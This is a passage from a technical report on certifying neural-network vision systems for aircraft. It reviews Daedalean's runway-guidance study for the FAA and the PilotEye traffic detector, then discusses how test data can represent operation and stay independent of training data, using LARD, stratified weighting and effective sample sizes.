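In the same assessment, a silent loss of traffic detection with no other aircraft nearby is Major when a pilot is flying and Hazardous when the aircraft flies itself. The allowable rate is therefore 100 times higher with a pilot. This difference depends on crews staying as alert to traffic as they would be without the system, which Cima and colleagues explicitly assume. That assumption is doubtful for a system that works well, because people tend to stop checking equipment that is nearly always right. The applicant could test it in a simulator by disabling the detector without telling the crew. If pilots noticed the traffic in time in all of about 300 independent trials, this would show with 95% confidence that they miss it less than 1% of the time. The pilots should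 have used the system long enough to trust it, because crews new to the equipment will probably be more alert than usual.

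## Daedalean's landing and traffic-detection systems under review

Engineers and regulators have tested learning assurance mainly on two camera systems from Daedalean. One finds a runway and guides the pilot towards it, and the other looks for nearby aircraft. The public evidence is more detailed for the landing system, but it comes from a study that Daedalean did for the FAA without the independent test set that the W-shaped process requires. The traffic detector came closer to market. The US avionics manufacturer Avidyne applied for its approval in December 2021 and was still waiting in October 2025.

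### From a camera image to a landing path

The landing system that Balduzzi and colleagues describe uses one forward-facing camera, which takes six 12.3-megapixel images a second. A neural network finds runways in each image, and conventional software tracks them from one image to the next. After the pilot selects a runway, the system crops the image to that runway, resizes the crop to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to a second network.

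The second network estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, including the angle between its sides and the point where they would meet if extended. Six numbers are enough because an aircraft's position and orientation have three coordinates each. Conventional software converts the numbers into the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and a Kalman filter smooths the result.

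A single camera can't distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one farther away, so the software looks up the runway's width in a database. If the stored width is 5% too large, the calculated distance and height are also 5% too large, although the approach angles are still correct.

The second network consists of four networks of the same design, each with about 2.25 million weights and trained from different random starting weights. The system averages their outputs. Each network also estimates the uncertainty of its own output, and any differences among the four outputs increase the total uncertainty.

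The ODD covers hard-surface runways in daylight, with visibility of at least 4 kilometers. It ends 0.3 nautical miles (about 550 meters) before the runway, so the study did not evaluate the landing itself, although its title includes the word "autoland".

### The goals of the FAA study

The project ran from September 2020 to September 2021, and AVweb (2022) reported that the FAA had published the results on 23 May 2022. Balduzzi and colleagues list five goals, which Daedalean later condensed into two on its website:

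- to find out whether the W-shaped process can satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification rules
- to assess camera-based landing guidance as a backup for other navigation systems, for example when GPS fails

The report's other goals are mostly to inform future FAA policy. Daedalean wrote the whole report, and a notice at the front states that it is not FAA policy.

### Two flights in Florida

The flight tests took place on 31 March 2021 at airports on Florida's Atlantic coast. An Avidyne pilot flew a modified Cessna 182 with two FAA staff on board as observers. The onboard computer recorded the camera images, the system's outputs and the aircraft's GPS position.

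The summary gives a total of 18 approaches. The main text also describes a final landing at Melbourne after each flight, which makes 20.

| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Result according to the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Guidance on all four, with brief interruptions on two during sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Guidance on two, none on the other two |
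| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Guidance on all three, with distance and height slightly too low on the first |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance that began later as the light faded |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 2 | Guidance in daylight, none after sunset |

Both failures at Vero Beach happened because a parallel runway came into view first. The system detected that its estimates were very uncertain and gave no guidance, which is a fairly safe way to fail. But seven approaches at an unfamiliar airport, two of which failed, are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if the approaches were independent, the 90% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 66%.

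The appendix contains worse results. According to its captions, the system twice tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. Daedalean had not finished the out-of-distribution monitor and had switched it off for the flights. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the current version easily recognizes this situation. The captions also assign approaches to different runways than the main text does, so readers cannot calculate a reliable success rate for each runway from the report.

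The GPS recordings allow only a rough check of accuracy. On the first approach, the guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent. The team assumed the GPS position could be off by 10 meters. At the end of the evaluated approach, an error of that size changes the measured angle by almost 0.4 degrees, so GPS could not confirm the system's accuracy there, where it matters most.

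Vero Beach was new to the network, but the surrounding landscape was familiar because Daedalean had made three data collection flights in the area for these tests, with a similar camera and computer. The approaches to Vero Beach therefore give some evidence that the system works on a new runway in a familiar region, but not that it would work in mountains or desert.

AVweb's summary describes the system's performance as robust on both trained and untrained runways, but the FAA pilots' only recorded comment on performance was that, in the evening, they could see a runway the system did not detect. The evening light was outside the ODD, so the system did not violate its requirements, but a pilot might well have expected help then.

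### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar runways

The flights were a demonstration, and most of the generalization evidence comes from stored images. Daedalean trained the second network on more than 200,000 labeled photographs from 14 airports, plus about 30,000 synthetic images. An approach takes about 90 seconds and yields 540 images, so the photographs amount to roughly 370 approaches.

Daedalean set aside several validation sets of about 2,000 images each. Some contained random images from approaches that also supplied training images. Others contained whole approaches to runways that appeared in the training data, and one contained only runways absent from it. The table gives errors in one of the six numbers, the distance in the image from the start of the runway to the point where its sides would meet. Balduzzi and colleagues present these figures as an example from one stage of training.

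| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Errors within one stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from familiar approaches | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Unfamiliar runways | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

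The median error is 11 times larger on unfamiliar runways than on the random images. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network memorized some aspects of the training runways and needs more varied data, a simpler design or stronger alterations to the training images.

The last column, which shows the share of errors within one predicted standard deviation, is just as worrying. For a well-calibrated network with bell-shaped errors, that share should be about 68%. On unfamiliar runways it was only 27%, so the network was far too confident where it was least accurate. The Kalman filter would then give the network's measurements too much weight.

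The out-of-distribution monitor uses the same uncertainty estimates. It separated images of runways from false detections quite well, but Daedalean tested it on images that contained no runway. That test gives little reason to think the monitor would reject a real but unfamiliar runway.

Balduzzi and colleagues also blurred parts of the images to find out which parts the network used. Its answers depended mostly on the runway's edges and corners and on the horizon. This is reassuring because a network that relied on a nearby hangar would probably fail at other airports, but the test does not show how accurate this network would be at those airports.

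### A bound based on a million imaginary images

Balduzzi and colleagues considered complexity-based bounds too weak for this network and chose a bound based on evaluation data. They first divided each error by the uncertainty that the network had stated for it. Assuming that these normalized errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of at most 5, they calculated how far the average in operation could be from the measured average:

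margin = 5.8 × 5 / √n

The factor 5.8 corresponds to a risk of one in ten million that any of the report's limits is wrong. When n is one million, the margin is 0.029. The measured average for the horizontal position of the point where the runway's sides meet was 0.284, so the average in operation should lie between 0.255 and 0.313.

Daedalean had no test set. It used the averages from the validation images and assumed, "for the sake of the example", that a million test images would give the same result. With 10,000 independent images, the margin would be 0.29, ten times as wide as with a million.

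The images were not independent either. The team found that errors had a correlation time of about three seconds, or 18 images. A million images would then count as about 55,000 independent ones, and the margin would grow to 0.12. Even that is optimistic, because the calculation subtracts the average error of each approach before measuring correlation, and so leaves out any error that stays the same throughout an approach, such as consistently misjudging one runway.

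An error of this kind had occurred. One runway in the validation data had a clear bias that would have shifted the estimated approach angle, and Balduzzi and colleagues left it out of the calculation. They disclosed this and attributed the bias to a lack of training data, but a generalization bound is supposed to cover such cases. Without that runway, the bound no longer applies to the whole ODD.

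Normalized errors are also an incomplete measure of safety, because a network can reduce them by outputting a larger uncertainty without becoming more accurate. The applicant would need a separate limit on that uncertainty before a safety engineer could convert the bound into meters.

The team then simulated two approaches 20 times each, adding random errors that matched the calculated limits. The Kalman filter removed the large outliers. But the simulation treated errors in successive images as independent, despite the three-second correlation, so it probably overstates how well the filter would work in flight.

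Building the missing test set would have been feasible. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, plus six weeks of labeling by 20 people. At 90 seconds per approach, 46 hours is about 1,850 approaches. The number of different runways would matter more than the number of images, since all 1,850 approaches could be to the same airport.

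### No verdict from the FAA

The report contains no FAA conclusion about the W-shaped process. Its introduction refers to a concluding chapter, but the report ends with the safety assessment and an appendix. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the process produced evidence of generalization and provides everything needed for a complete safety assessment.

They also acknowledge several gaps:

- **Coverage.** They divided the aircraft's possible positions into 1,000 cells, and about 30% of the cells contained no images. They had too few images in bad weather and needed more from deserts and from runways wider than 50 meters.
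- **Hardware and software.** The system ran on an ordinary computer with a graphics processor, using software that was not meant to satisfy DO-178C.
- **Monitoring.** Some functions for detecting failures did not exist yet.
- **Correlated errors.** A full analysis would have to find their cause or use a filter designed for them.

The report also matches the W-shaped process to the objectives of DO-178C, with the two test-set evaluations replacing conventional test cases. Daedalean had neither the test set nor the final hardware, so the project did not try out this part of the process.

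The study does show that the process can find real weaknesses. Daedalean kept some runways out of the training data and so discovered that the network had memorized familiar ones. The network would have looked ready if Daedalean had tested it only on random images.

### PilotEye and its missed dates

Avidyne and Daedalean announced their traffic detector, PilotEye, in July 2021. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio through a system called ADS-B, but gliders, drones and older airplanes often do not. Avidyne's *PilotEye A.I. Vision System* (2023) says the product can detect aircraft that do not broadcast, as well as birds. The companies also planned landing guidance and help with choosing an emergency landing site, but none of the announced functions would land the airplane, according to *Your artificial co-pilot is on the way*, an article from AOPA, the US pilots' association.

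In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to existing aircraft types. Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, based on company information, reports that EASA was to validate the approval at the same time and that the intended assurance level was C. Avidyne supplies the computer and display, and Daedalean supplies the neural network software. By April 2022, both authorities had issued project-specific documents: an issue paper from the FAA and a Certification Review Item from EASA.

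In its roadmap from this period, Daedalean promised level C certification of both traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023. It planned an upgrade to level B in 2024, for emergency landings in which the system controls the aircraft. That upgrade would have exceeded the limit in EASA's 2024 concept paper.

The target date for certifying the traffic-detection system then moved several times. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected certification by the end of 2024 or early in 2025. Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, told Aerospace Testing International that the system's novelty put the company's target date at risk.

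By June 2025, the expected date was the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025). Daedalean was also seeking approval for a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. Three and a half years after the application, the authorities had completed two of four planned audits. The third audit of airborne software usually covers verification, so the authorities had probably not yet formally reviewed the final test results.

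In August 2025, the drone developer Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean, with plans to use the technology in its own uncrewed aircraft (Alcock, 2025, *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean*). The sale closed in December for 180 million Swiss francs (ASDNews, 2025, *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean*). Destinus said that civil work would continue, but also that the purchase would speed up military uses such as navigation without satellite signals. The sale did not by itself end the PilotEye application, because Avidyne is the applicant, but Avidyne still depends on Daedalean's software.

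In October 2025, AOPA reported that no authority had yet certified any safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation, which would include safety-critical neural-network vision functions. It is unclear whether PilotEye, Ailumina Vista or a competing product has been approved since.

### What approval as a pilot aid would show

Balduzzi and colleagues assessed the landing system both as a pilot aid and as part of an aircraft that lands itself. For the pilot aid, they class wrong guidance without warning as a Major failure, which leads to level C. In the self-landing aircraft, the same failure is Catastrophic and leads to level A, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. On the scale for large airplanes, the allowable rate of Catastrophic failures is 10,000 times lower than that of Major ones, even though the network and its errors are the same in both uses.

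The lower level depends on a pilot who can see the real runway and notice that the guidance is wrong. The display helps by drawing the network's estimate over the camera image. If the drawn outline matches the runway, the network's six numbers are correct. However, if the database has the wrong runway width, the outline can match while the height and distance are wrong, as happened at Vero Beach. An aircraft without a pilot would need an independent source of position to catch errors in either the network's output or the database.

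Approval at level C would still be useful to later applicants, because an authority would have had to decide what counts as enough data, an acceptable test set and a sound conversion to aircraft hardware. These questions also arise at level A, the highest assurance level, where research has continued even without a first approval. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) examined how to argue for a learned runway alignment system at that level.

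Years of safe service as a pilot aid would be weaker evidence than they might seem. Even a large fleet could not fly enough hours to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and someone would also have to notice the failures. If the traffic detector and the pilot both miss a glider that passes at a safe distance, normally no one records the miss. An operator could compare the detector's recordings with ADS-B data, but this would reveal only missed aircraft that were broadcasting, and the detector is most valuable for spotting aircraft that are not.

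Landing guidance is easier to check after a flight because every completed approach ends at a runway whose position is known. Aircraft using the system as a pilot aid could record thousands of approaches to runways absent from the network's training data, in whatever weather their owners chose to fly. Those recordings would be much better evidence of how the network performs on unfamiliar runways than seven approaches to Vero Beach.

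## Whether flight data can be a fair sample of operation

A test-set bound applies to operation only if the test images are i.i.d. draws from the operational distribution. In operation, images arrive in long streams, each similar to the last, but a developer can still sample them independently. With recordings of every landing a fleet makes, the developer could pick landings at random and take one random image from each. No such recordings exist for a camera that is not yet in service, so developers assemble their data from test flights, old videos and simulators.

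Daedalean keeps its images private, so outside researchers often use a public collection called LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), from a French group that includes Airbus.

### How the LARD images were made

Most images in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) come from Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery from any chosen camera position. It also includes 103 real images, taken from videos of airliner landings and labeled by hand. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the collection with three virtual globes and two flight simulators. Both versions describe the aircraft's position and orientation with six parameters.

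| | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.15 to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 0.28 to 6 km from the runway threshold |
| Sideways angle from the centerline | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Angle of descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Yaw | Up to 10° either way | Up to 24°, or 18.5° close in |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | Up to 10° either way | Up to 30°, or 10° close in |
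| How values were drawn | Bell curve around the middle of each range | Uniformly within each range |
| Synthetic images | About 16,700 | About 110,000 |

The ODD also requires clear daylight and standard runway markings. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, explain that they excluded bad weather and night because Google Earth Studio could not simulate them realistically. That is reasonable for a research data set, but these restrictions reflect the limits of the tool, and an airline would have to switch such a detector off in cloud.

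*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that only 7,868 of 12,212 LARD training images, or 64%, met its version of the narrow ODD. The bell curves may partly explain this, since they have no hard limits and an image falls outside the ODD if any one parameter does. If each of six independent parameters stays within its range 93% of the time, all six do only about 65% of the time.

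Bougacha and colleagues criticize the first version for producing unrealistic landings. It also covered only single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic. For the new version, they started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 with poor satellite imagery. They then drew ten random positions in each of three distance bands for every runway.

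### From simulated runways to real ones

Ducoffe and colleagues published no detector results, and Bougacha and colleagues tested their detectors only on synthetic images. The best evidence on real images comes from *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), by Chigot, Wilson and colleagues at Airbus and the aerospace university ISAE-SUPAERO. They trained the same type of detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 US airports, on 10,000 images from the X-Plane 12 flight simulator, and on both sets together. They tested each version on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight airports that were in none of the training sets.

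The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more runways and draws more accurate boxes around them. Half of the synthetic images showed night scenes.

| Training images | Real daytime images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The detector trained on synthetic images did about as well by day as the one trained on real images, and far better at night. Chigot and colleagues had pretrained all the detectors on a large set of ordinary photographs, which may partly explain why training on synthetic images worked well.

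The results also show why synthetic images make a poor test set. Nobody could have predicted the score of 43 on real night images from the simulator alone. EASA therefore wants test data to come ideally from real sources, with synthetic data as a complement for cases such as the edge of the flight envelope. Cappi and colleagues agree that an applicant must justify using synthetic images, but leave how to do so to future work.

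### Two readings of "uniformly"

EASA's 2024 concept paper describes representativeness as verification that the data have been "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" and independently sampled from the input space. The wording is ambiguous because uniform sampling, in statistics, makes every part of a range equally likely, whereas the right distribution for a bound on R is the one the aircraft meets in operation. The two are the same only if all conditions are equally common.

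LARD 2.0 shows how far a dataset can differ from operation. In the farthest distance band, Bougacha and colleagues drew the roll angle uniformly between −30° and +30°, so two-thirds of the images in that band show an aircraft banked by more than 10°. Airliners lined up with a runway fly with their wings nearly level most of the time. A detector would therefore score much worse on these images than in service if it struggled with tilted runways, and better if it struggled only with level approaches.

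By "representative", EASA probably means representative of the operational distribution, since its glossary applies the term to a data set whose key characteristics are distributed much as they are in the intended application. Uniform coverage is a matter of completeness, for which a developer wants enough examples of every condition, however rare.

Cappi and colleagues use a definition from industry standards work that requires the data to cover the full range of every ODD parameter and to match the specified distribution of each one. The definition does not use the word "uniformly", but it leaves open who specifies the distribution. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA prescribes no method for setting it. An applicant could therefore specify a uniform distribution, collect uniform data and pass the check without learning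 anything about the error rate in service.

### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

A developer can cover rare conditions well and still estimate the operational error. The method is to divide operation into groups, called strata, test each one separately, and weight the results by how often each stratum occurs:

R̂ = Σ wₕ R̂ₕ

Here wₕ is the share of operation in stratum h and R̂ₕ is the error measured there. Suppose a developer tests a runway detector on 10,000 independent images, divided equally among four conditions.

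| Condition | Share of operation | Test images | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 85% | 2,500 | 1% |
| Haze | 10% | 2,500 | 4% |
| Dusk | 4% | 2,500 | 8% |
| Snow | 1% | 2,500 | 20% |

The unweighted average error over all 10,000 images is 8.25%, and the weighted average is 1.77%. Another airline that operates 60% of the time in clear daylight, 20% in haze, 15% at dusk and 5% in snow can reuse the same test results and get a weighted average of 3.6%.

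Hoeffding's inequality also works with weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √( (ln(1/δ)/2) × Σ wₕ²/nₕ )

where nₕ is the number of test images in stratum h. At 95% confidence the margin in the example is 2.1 percentage points. A simple random sample of 10,000 operational images would give a tighter margin of 1.2 points, because most of its images would come from the clear days that dominate the average. But it would contain only about 100 images of snow, too few to measure the error there with any precision. For a safety assessment, a slightly looser average is usually a fair price for knowing that the detector fails on one snowy image in five.

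Some of the weights are easy to find. EASA mentions weather offices as a source of data, and airline schedules show which runways a fleet uses and when. ADS-B broadcasts record the paths aircraft fly, and Bougacha and colleagues built their generator to accept these recordings. But the developer needs to know how often conditions occur together, because they are linked. For example, Cappi and colleagues note that the weather in Toulouse differs from the weather in Montreal.

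There may be no records for other conditions, such as sun glare on a wet runway or a dirty lens. A wrong weight makes the error estimate wrong, and the margin does not allow for this. If snow made up 3% of operation instead of 1%, with fewer clear days to compensate, the weighted error would be 2.15% instead of 1.77%.

Weighting cannot help with a stratum that has no images, but the developer can assume that every image from it would be a failure. If the table had no results for snow, this assumption would raise the estimate to 2.57%. The images within each stratum must also be a fair sample of it, so images of haze over one airport in June are not enough to represent haze everywhere.

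### What goodness-of-fit tests miss

To check whether data match a known distribution, EASA suggests standard statistical tests on parameters such as altitude, time of day and image brightness. The simplest, a Z-test, can compare the average in the data with the expected one. A chi-square test sorts the data into bins and adds up the differences between the observed counts O and the expected counts E:

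χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose a developer expects 100 dark, 250 medium and 650 bright images in a sample of 1,000, but finds 100, 200 and 700. The chi-squared statistic is 0 + 10 + 3.8 = 13.8. With three bins, a fair sample would give a value above 6.0 only 5% of the time, so the developer should conclude that the sample has too many bright images.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. For every altitude, it compares the share of the data below that altitude with the expected share, and takes the largest difference. At the usual 5% level, a set of n images fails if this difference exceeds about 1.36/√n. The limit is 13.6 percentage points with 100 images, but only 1.4 points with 10,000. An applicant with little data could pass easily, while one with a lot of data could fail over a discrepancy too small to matter. A better approach would be to state in advance how large a mismatch is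 acceptable and show that the true one is smaller.

Testing one parameter at a time also misses errors in how the parameters are combined. A data set could have the right shares of images from Toulouse and Montreal and the right share of snowy images, even if every snowy image came from Toulouse.

The larger problem is that altitude and brightness describe very little of an image. EASA accepts that such parameters may be "too shallow" for images and that nobody can list every possible background. Cappi and colleagues compared LARD's training and test sets by plotting the runway's position in the image, its size and the shape of its bounding box. The plots were similar, but all of these measurements come from the runway's corners, so replacing each picture with a line drawing of the same runway would not change them. They also assumed that the test set faithfully represented the ODD, so the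 similarity between the two sets is no evidence that either resembles operation.

For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same aircraft positions with all five image sources, so the position and attitude parameters matched apart from discarded images and small alignment differences. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane but poorly on the other four sources, probably because it had learned the simulator's textures. Even a perfect score on every test of position and angle would not have revealed this problem.

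Despite this result, X-Plane can be a useful source of training data. Chigot and colleagues also trained a detector on X-Plane images, and it coped with real daytime scenes. The result shows that whether two sets of images are alike for a particular network depends on features that the developer may not have thought to measure. EASA suggests methods that compare whole images, such as the distribution discriminator described earlier, but these need extensive testing of their own.

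### How much a landing is worth

Goodness-of-fit tests and error bounds assume independent data, but images from one landing share the same runway, sky and camera. Ducoffe and colleagues chose to generate a few hundred images per runway and warned that thousands would bring "low independence between each image".

The effect on an average is easy to calculate if any two images from the same landing have errors with correlation ρ and different landings are independent. With n images in total and m from each landing, the effective sample size is:

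n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent images that would estimate the average error equally well. Consider 1,000 landings with 600 images each, and a correlation of 0.5:

n_eff = 600,000 / (1 + 599 × 0.5) ≈ 2,000

A correlation of 0.5 is high but plausible. For a detector that is wrong on 2% of images overall, it means that when the detector is wrong on one image from a landing, it has a 51% chance of being wrong on any other image from that landing. This could happen if most errors come from a few runways that the detector cannot recognize.

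| Images used from each of 1,000 landings | Total images | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 |
| 60 | 60,000 | 1,967 |
| 600 | 600,000 | 1,997 |

Ten images per landing provide 91% of the information in all 600, so a developer should label a few images from each landing and spend the rest of the labelling budget on more landings. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of landings divided by ρ, however many images each landing provides.

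Treating the 600,000 images as independent would give a Hoeffding margin of 0.16 percentage points at 95% confidence. Using the effective sample size of 2,000 instead gives 2.7 points, but only approximately, because Hoeffding's proof does not cover effective sample sizes. A rigorous alternative is to treat each landing's average error as a single score between 0 and 1. With 1,000 independent landings, the margin is then 3.9 points, and the developer doesn't need to know ρ.

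Landings at the same airport may also be related. If the 1,000 landings were split evenly among 20 airports, and the average errors of any two landings at the same airport had a correlation of only 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 170 independent landings.

LARD has 14,433 training images from 32 runways and 2,221 synthetic test images from 79. If images of the same runway had a correlation of 0.5, the same arithmetic would make the training images worth about 64 independent ones and the much smaller test set worth about 150. The 200 daytime test images of Chigot and colleagues, from eight airports, would be worth about 15. That is too few for the one-point daytime difference between training on real and synthetic images to be convincing, though the large difference at night still is.

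Estimating ρ requires comparing how much the errors vary between landings with how much they vary within a landing. The three-second correlation time from Daedalean's FAA study can't replace this comparison, because it leaves out errors that last for a whole approach.

### Defining the domain first

Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, argue that a developer can make the i.i.d. assumption true through the way the test is set up. Their audit catalog comes from TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company, and Johannes Kepler University Linz, and covers AI systems in general. It requires a "Stochastic Application Domain Definition" with three parts:

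1. A description of how the inputs arise and where the system will operate.
2. The technical requirements for the inputs, such as camera settings.
3. A sampling procedure precise enough for another party to draw its own independent sample from the domain.

The third part removes the ambiguity in EASA's wording by specifying which distribution the score refers to. In the catalog's example, a system looks for scratches on metal parts, 80% of which are blue and 20% red. If it judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, it scores 80% on a random sample from production but 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each color. Either sample may be legitimate, but nobody can interpret the score without knowing which one the developer used.

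Under this approach, a test set is representative if its examples were drawn independently and at random by the stated procedure. The developer must then show by a statistical test that performance exceeds a predetermined minimum. Schweighofer and colleagues calculate that 94 correct answers out of 100 do not demonstrate accuracy above 90% at the 5% significance level, but 188 out of 200 do.

For a runway detector, the procedure might be to choose landings at random from the participating airlines' schedules for the past year, record the same flights this year with the intended camera, and take one image from a random moment in each recording. This would be expensive, but airlines could carry the cameras on ordinary flights without showing the output to the pilots. An authority could repeat the procedure and check the result, which makes it much better than a general assurance that the data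 are representative.

Schweighofer and colleagues concede that nobody can fully formalize the written definition and that readers will interpret it slightly differently. They borrow a legal idea, the "average informed user", to settle what it covers. This works better for a factory machine under fixed lighting than for a camera over open country. Two well-informed pilots could easily disagree about whether a runway under patchy snow counts as clear.

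### Airports, weather and cameras that come later

The opposing view is that no procedure can sample conditions that do not exist yet. A random sample of last year's landings cannot include an airport that opens next year, weather outside last year's range or images from a replacement camera installed later. Cappi and colleagues raise a version of this concern. They distinguish the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions a system may encounter, and describe the latter as impossible to specify.

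One form of the problem is what EASA calls a "novelty", an input that lies within every stated range but would fall outside the ODD if the developer had included a missing parameter. For example, a new field of solar panels beside a runway might produce reflections that cause detection errors, even though the light, distance and weather are all within limits. Sampling more images by the same procedure would not reveal this before the panels were installed.

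The objection is stronger for some of its examples than for others. The applicant controls the cameras, so the approval can name a camera model and require new tests before anyone changes it. New airports are partly covered if the developer samples by airport instead of by image. Bougacha and colleagues reserve about half of their 260 airports for testing. If those 130 were a random sample and a detector worked at all of them, it would fail at no more than 2.3% of similar airports, with 95% confidence. With the eight test airports of Chigot and colleagues, the limit would be 31%. These limits apply to a new airport only if it resembles the existing ones. The population in LARD 2.0 is busy airports with good satellite imagery, so the result would be weak evidence about a small airfield in the mountains.

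Weather and surroundings are harder, because they change without anyone's permission. The developer can at least include an allowance for them. If a share u of future operation falls outside the sampled domain, and the detector might always fail there, then

R ≤ (1 − u) × R_known + u

where R_known is the limit on the error inside the domain. If u is 1%, no amount of testing inside the domain can bring the guaranteed error below 1%. Assuming constant failure may seem harsh, but the training data probably lacked the same conditions as the test data.

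A developer could estimate u, the share of landings outside the domain, by reviewing new landings. If 3,000 randomly chosen landings included none outside the domain, u would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the period reviewed and covers only the out-of-domain landings that reviewers recognized, so someone has to keep checking after approval.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the statistical claim covers. Schweighofer and colleagues are right that a careful definition and a random draw can support a valid bound for a stated population. An authority can reasonably accept such a bound for the first years of a pilot aid, when u can plausibly be kept to a fraction of a percent. Relying on it for a target of 10⁻⁷ is much less reasonable, because nobody could show that unforeseen conditions are that rare.

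### Drawing the ODD around the recorded data

Another response is to restrict the system to conditions that the developer has already recorded. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate such an operational design domain (ODD) automatically. The method was tried on artificial data and an aviation example.

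Each recorded condition, such as a combination of altitude and speed, becomes the center of a smooth hill that is 1 at its peak and falls toward zero with distance. For a new condition x, the method combines the heights αᵢ(x) of all the hills at that point:

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two hills have heights of 0.5 and 0.4 at x and the rest are negligible, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition belongs to the ODD if the result reaches a threshold. The developer sets this threshold with separate recordings so that the ODD excludes only a small, chosen share of genuine conditions. If the result is too high for a condition known to be unsuitable, the method shrinks the hills responsible.

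This can capture links between parameters that an expert might overlook, such as a range of speeds that depends on altitude. It also prevents an applicant from claiming a large region based on a few flights in one corner of it. But the method can use only recorded parameters, so something new, such as the solar panels, would still appear to be inside the region.

The resulting ODD is also only a region, with no information about how often each condition occurs. Christensen and colleagues merge near-identical records before building the hills, so a condition flown 10,000 times has the same influence on the ODD as one flown once. They keep the number of visits separately as evidence of coverage. To estimate the average error in operation, an applicant would need those counts as weights and would have to show that the recorded flights were a fair sample of the service the aircraft will fly.

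## Keeping test data independent of training data

A test-set bound is valid only if the test data are a fair sample of operation and independent of everything the developer used to build the model. Without that independence, the model may do well on the test for reasons that won't carry over into service. EASA asks applicants to keep their data sets independent, but its only precise rule is that the sets must not share data points, which still allows them to be almost identical.

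### EASA's requirements

In the glossary of EASA's *Concept Paper* (Issue 02), two data sets are independent when they share no data and have "a certain level of statistical independence". Three parts of the guidance put this into practice:

- **DA-04**, an objective: the applicant decides what level of independence the training, validation and test sets must have.
- **DM-06**, an objective: the applicant divides the data into three sets that meet this requirement.
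- **DM-07-5**, a means of compliance: the applicant verifies that they do. For safety-related applications, the test set must have no data point in common with the other two.

EASA does not define how much statistical independence is enough, so applicants check their data against a level they chose themselves.

EASA suggests that applicants could relax the rule for low-criticality applications and accept some overlap between training and test data. This is hard to justify. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, found that 66 of the 103 test images in one release of a public set of mountain-rescue photographs were identical to training images. A detector that had memorized those 66 and failed on 10% of the rest would appear to have an error rate of only 3.6%. Software can find exact copies and the developer can delete them, so even a low-criticality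 project gains almost nothing by keeping them.

### Different images of the same scene

An airliner on approach flies at about 70 meters per second, so a camera that takes 30 frames a second moves 2.3 meters between frames. At a distance of three kilometers, a runway that is 100 pixels wide grows by less than a tenth of a pixel between frames. If the developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames to the training set and the rest to the test set, about 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbor in the training set, even though no frame is in both.

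Altered copies cause the same problem. If the developer rotates or crops photographs to get more data before dividing them into training and test sets, versions of one photograph can end up in both.

Even two separate flights to the same runway follow nearly the same descent path past the same hangars, roads and hills, so a network could learn to locate the runway by recognizing a hangar.

A random split of frames gives a test set that is a fair sample of the recorded flights, so it supports a valid bound on the model's performance at other moments of those flights. The bound does not cover new flights or new places. To measure performance on those, the developer has to assign each group of related images, such as all the frames from one flight or one place, to a single set.

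| What the developer holds out | What the test imitates | What the sets may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | Another moment of a recorded flight | Runway, weather, light, camera |
| Whole flights | A new flight to a known runway | Runway, surroundings, camera |
| Whole airports | A first flight to a new airport | Region, season, camera |
| A whole season | A known airport at a new time of year | Airports, camera |
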